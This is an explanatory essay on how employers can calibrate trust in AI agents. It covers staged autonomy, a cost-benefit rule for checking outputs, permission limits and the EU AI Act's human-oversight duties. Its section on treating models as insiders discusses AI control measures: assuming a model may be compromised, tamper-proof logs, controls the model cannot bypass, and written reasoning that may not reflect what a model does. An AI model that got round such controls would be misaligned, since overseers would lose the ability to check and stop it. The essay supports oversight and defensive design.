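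An employer can also start an agent on a few tasks and give it more as its record grows. A narrow start might spare people who expect perfection some disappointment, because early errors would do little harm and nobody would expect the agent to do everything. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) also describes this tendency to expect perfection. But some people trust a system too little at first, as the Air Force test pilots did with their collision avoidance system.

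Each stage needs a longer record than most managers would guess. If Marta's payments agent got 1% of payments wrong, it would still have about a 5% chance of making 300 in a row without an error. So 300 error-free payments are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but equally good evidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If Marta notices only half of the errors, she needs twice as many payments in each case.

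An agent's track record covers only the kind of work it has done. Three thousand correct payments to regular suppliers don't show that it can handle a new supplier abroad, and a new version of the model may need a fresh trial. Giving an agent more tasks in stages makes sense, mainly because it limits losses. Nobody seems to have tested whether it leaves people with better calibrated trust than giving the agent all its tasks at once.

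### When a check is worth its cost

Even perfectly calibrated trust doesn't tell staff which outputs to check. A simple rule is to check an output when:

chance of an error × loss from the error × chance of catching it > cost of the check

Suppose an error costs $500, a reviewer catches 70% of the errors in what she checks, and each check costs $4 of her time. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a check saves 0.02 × $500 × 0.7 = $7 on average, so she should check them all. If only 0.2% are wrong, it saves $0.70, and she should check a sample instead. The average saving equals the cost of a check at an error rate of about 1.1%.

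She still needs the sample because the error rate can change. If the system produces 1,000 outputs a day and she checks 50 at random, she will catch about one error every three weeks at the 0.2% rate. If an update raises the rate to 2%, she will catch three or four a week. Catching three or more in a week would be a strong sign that the rate had risen.

By the same rule, an explanation that cuts the cost of a check from $4 to $0.50 would make every output worth checking, even at the 0.2% error rate. An uncertainty score can help by identifying the outputs that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose it flags a tenth of them, with an error rate of 1.6%, while the rest have a rate of about 0.04%. Checking a flagged output then saves $5.60 on average, which is more than the $4 cost of the check, although checking an average output is still not worthwhile.

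A reviewer's chance of catching an error depends on how much she has to check. If she tires and catches only 30% of errors, a check at the 2% rate saves $3 and no longer pays for itself. Her employer would usually do better to give her fewer outputs and more time for each than to have her stop checking.

The rule works badly for rare disasters. Suppose one error in 100 costs $100,000 and the others cost $500 each. At the 0.2% error rate, a check saves about $2.09 on average, so under the rule the company should still check only a sample. If the rare error costs $500,000, a check saves about $7.69, and the company should check everything. The decision therefore depends on the size of a loss that the company may never have seen. The average also doesn't reflect that one such loss could close a small firm, and the rule leaves out losses to people outside the firm unless someone adds them.

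### Keeping the skill to check

The rule also ignores that checking keeps reviewers in practice. A reviewer who handles only a few doubtful cases a week may slowly lose the ability to judge them, which lowers her catch rate and makes each later check look less worthwhile.

As de Jong argues, single-session experiments can't show whether people are learning, since people can make better decisions on the day without learning anything. Fernandes and colleagues found that language models improved people's performance but left them overconfident about their own accuracy. Riedl and Bogert followed chess players over time and found that whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use AI feedback.

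People could even come to depend on prompts to reflect. Someone who questions an output only when the software prompts them may stop doing so when the software changes. De Jong also thinks beginners and experts need different support. Withholding the AI's answer may help a new claims handler learn, but an expert may find it tedious or take it as a sign that the employer doubts her competence.

In 1983, Bainbridge suggested that process plant operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or else practise on a simulator. The three claims a day that Farah decides alone would serve the same purpose. But a random sample would contain few unusual claims, which are the ones where the insurer most needs her judgement, so the insurer should add some difficult old cases. It would also have to count this practice as part of her work, because she will have a reason to rush it if it comes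 out of her time for the other 57 claims.

### Distrust built into the organisation

All of these measures depend on people paying attention. Organisations have long guarded against failure with procedures that don't require employees to be suspicious of each other. For example, an auditor examines the accounts of honest and dishonest staff alike, and the clerk who adds a supplier can't also approve the payment.

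The same approach can work for AI. Suppose Marta's agent can pay only into accounts that a person has confirmed by phone. It then can't pay a forged invoice with new bank details, even if Marta approves the invoice without reading it. A limit on permissions still works at the end of a long day, when she may be paying less attention.

Limits can also reduce how much she needs to check. In the earlier example, most of the agent's errors cost £200, but one in 20 sent £50,000 to a fraudster, so the average error cost £2,690. If the agent needs a manager's approval to pay more than £5,000, and this limits the loss from each fraud to £5,000, the average falls to £440. Checking every payment carefully was worthwhile only if the average error cost more than £1,200, so she could now reasonably stop doing that. However, a manager must handle large genuine invoices, and a fraudster might send several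 small forgeries instead.

A second check adds less than it seems to if the two checks aren't independent. If Marta catches half of the errors and an auditor catches half of those she misses, together they catch 75%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and each catches only 30% of the errors they see, together they catch 51%, about what Marta caught alone. Two AI models trained on similar data can have a similar problem if they overlook the same forgeries.

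### Treating models as insiders

In October 2026, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued for this approach in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He observes that engineers could trace what older software did to particular lines of code, but can't explain a model's behaviour that way. Companies still give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. In his view, a developer's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility, and it should treat advanced models as it treats powerful insiders, who may make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control even if they mean no harm.

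Companies already give employees separate identities, limit their access and record what they do. Nadella wants the equivalent for models, with the controls outside the model so that it can't bypass them. He lists seven principles:

- No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should be the only check on its own work.
- Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter.
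- Testing should cover the whole system and never stop, and should include attacks and breakdowns as well as tasks that go well.
- Each company should be able to set its own limits on a model's access and actions.
- Whoever audits a model should be able to do so without relying on that model.
- Companies should assume that a model is compromised, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.
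- After a failure, companies should promptly tell the people affected and share what went wrong.

He also insists that people be able to read a model's reasoning, but doesn't consider that enough, because nobody yet knows how to make the written reasoning reliably reflect what the model is doing. Using one model to watch another may only produce "nested black boxes". He concludes that the most trustworthy system will be the one that "enables us to trust the model the least".

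With this approach, Marta would need less trust in the model but more in the software that enforces its permissions and in the people who set them. That is still an improvement if the permission system is simpler and easier to test than the model. Nadella's advice also favours Microsoft's own products, since the company sells AI and security software.

The comparison with employees has limits. The threat of dismissal may deter an employee from stealing, but an employer can't count on it to deter a model. Thousands of companies may also use the same model and suffer the same failure on the same day, which is a reason for stronger controls than an employee would need. The emergency brake helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and in Anthropic's experiment few testers refused a dangerous command. It also can't undo what the system has already done, such as sending an email.

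Someone must also be responsible for the agent. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) recommends that every agent have an identity and that the organisation know who is accountable for the agent's behaviour. If that person can't change the agent's permissions or stop it, they will be blamed for behaviour they can't control.

### Whether controls help people to trust

Safeguards can make it easier to trust a system because people have less to lose. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) uses a questionnaire to measure people's readiness to trust a technology. One of the questionnaire's four parts covers *structural assurance*, the belief that reliable legal, contractual or physical safeguards support the technology's use. The link between this belief and trust is an assumption built into the questionnaire, so a high score can't prove that adding safeguards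 makes people trust more.

Beltrão and colleagues also recommend moderate to high trust and treat complete trust as a possible warning sign, although the right level depends on the system.

People can also read controls as a sign of distrust, which may be why binding contracts reduced trust between people in the study by Malhotra and Murnighan. A payment cap on an agent should do less of this harm, since the agent can't take offence. But a control on the system can still damage trust when it is also a control on the staff, as when a log of the agent's payments also times Marta's approvals.

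The strictness of a control therefore seems to matter less than whom it restricts. If the insurer limits the system and gives Farah the right to stop it, she has evidence that the insurer values her judgement, but she has reason to think otherwise if she must justify every change to a draft while the system's drafts go through unexplained. An employer could test this by giving similar teams the same agent with different controls, then measuring how many errors they catch and how much they trust the agent and the employer.

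### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these measures compulsory for "high-risk" systems. These systems include those for certain listed uses in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Marta's payments agent would probably not count as high-risk, but software that an employer used to rank staff probably would.

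The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out how providers, the companies that develop such systems, must make human oversight possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely on outputs automatically or too much
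- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must also each confirm a match independently before anyone acts on it, though some uses in policing and border control are exempt.

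The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act covers. Employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

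These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

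The requirement on automation bias is the weak point. People can know about the bias and still have it, and the study of skin lesions gives little reason to expect that information alone will help much. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The Act also deals with automation bias mainly through what the provider supplies, while the employer controls the workload and targets that make people skip checks. An overseer who has seven minutes for a file that takes 12 to read can be aware of automation bias and still approve the file unread. The deployer's duty to provide "necessary support" could include giving overseers enough time to check, but this isn't explicit in the article.

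IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the researcher Johannes Walter, who warns that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". An employer that wants more than formal compliance could plant known errors in the output its overseers check and report how many they catch.

### Systems that respond to people

Everything so far assumes that the system has a fixed level of capability and that people should adjust their trust to it. John Lee, who did much to establish that aim, later criticised it. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argue that research on calibration neglects the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation, studying how automation influences people but not how people can influence automation. They propose that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, rather than aim to maximise trust or even to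 calibrate it. To support that process, automation needs *responsivity*, the ability to anticipate what people need and adapt to it as the situation changes.

Suppose Farah keeps raising the payments in drafts about water damage. On the calibration view, she should learn to trust those drafts less. A responsive system would detect the pattern and prompt her for the reason, and her answer would show that it had been using last year's repair prices. The disagreement would then improve the system as well as Farah's opinion of it. A responsive system would also alert her to a missing document during a task, where another system might rely on a general warning in the manual.

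Responsivity is harder to measure than accuracy. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee propose five working criteria for it. The machine should have the resources for its task and signal when it lacks them, anticipate the person's needs, make clear who does what, understand the context, and put shared goals first. They found support for all five in earlier research, but had not yet turned them into a finished test or tried it on people.

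The last criterion raises the question of whose goals count as shared. Chiou and Jessica Lee use the example of a commander's goals, which they want the machine to put above the operator's. In Farah's office, the equivalent would be the insurer's goals. If the insurer wants low payouts and Farah wants fair ones, a system can respond skilfully to everything she does and still work against her. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) is sympathetic to Chiou and John Lee's approach but says that more responsive systems will require research on human values, social norms and conflicts.

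People using a responsive system also need to calibrate their trust. Farah still needs to know how often the drafts are wrong to decide which to check, and a system that keeps adapting to her is harder to learn. The logistics experts found that frequent improvements disrupted their trust. A system that fits Farah's habits may also adopt her mistakes, or feel more trustworthy without making fewer errors. The criticism is strongest where people and an agent work out a task together and no one can define a correct answer in advance. Payments and policy terms usually have a correct answer, so an employer can make the system more responsive and still count its errors.
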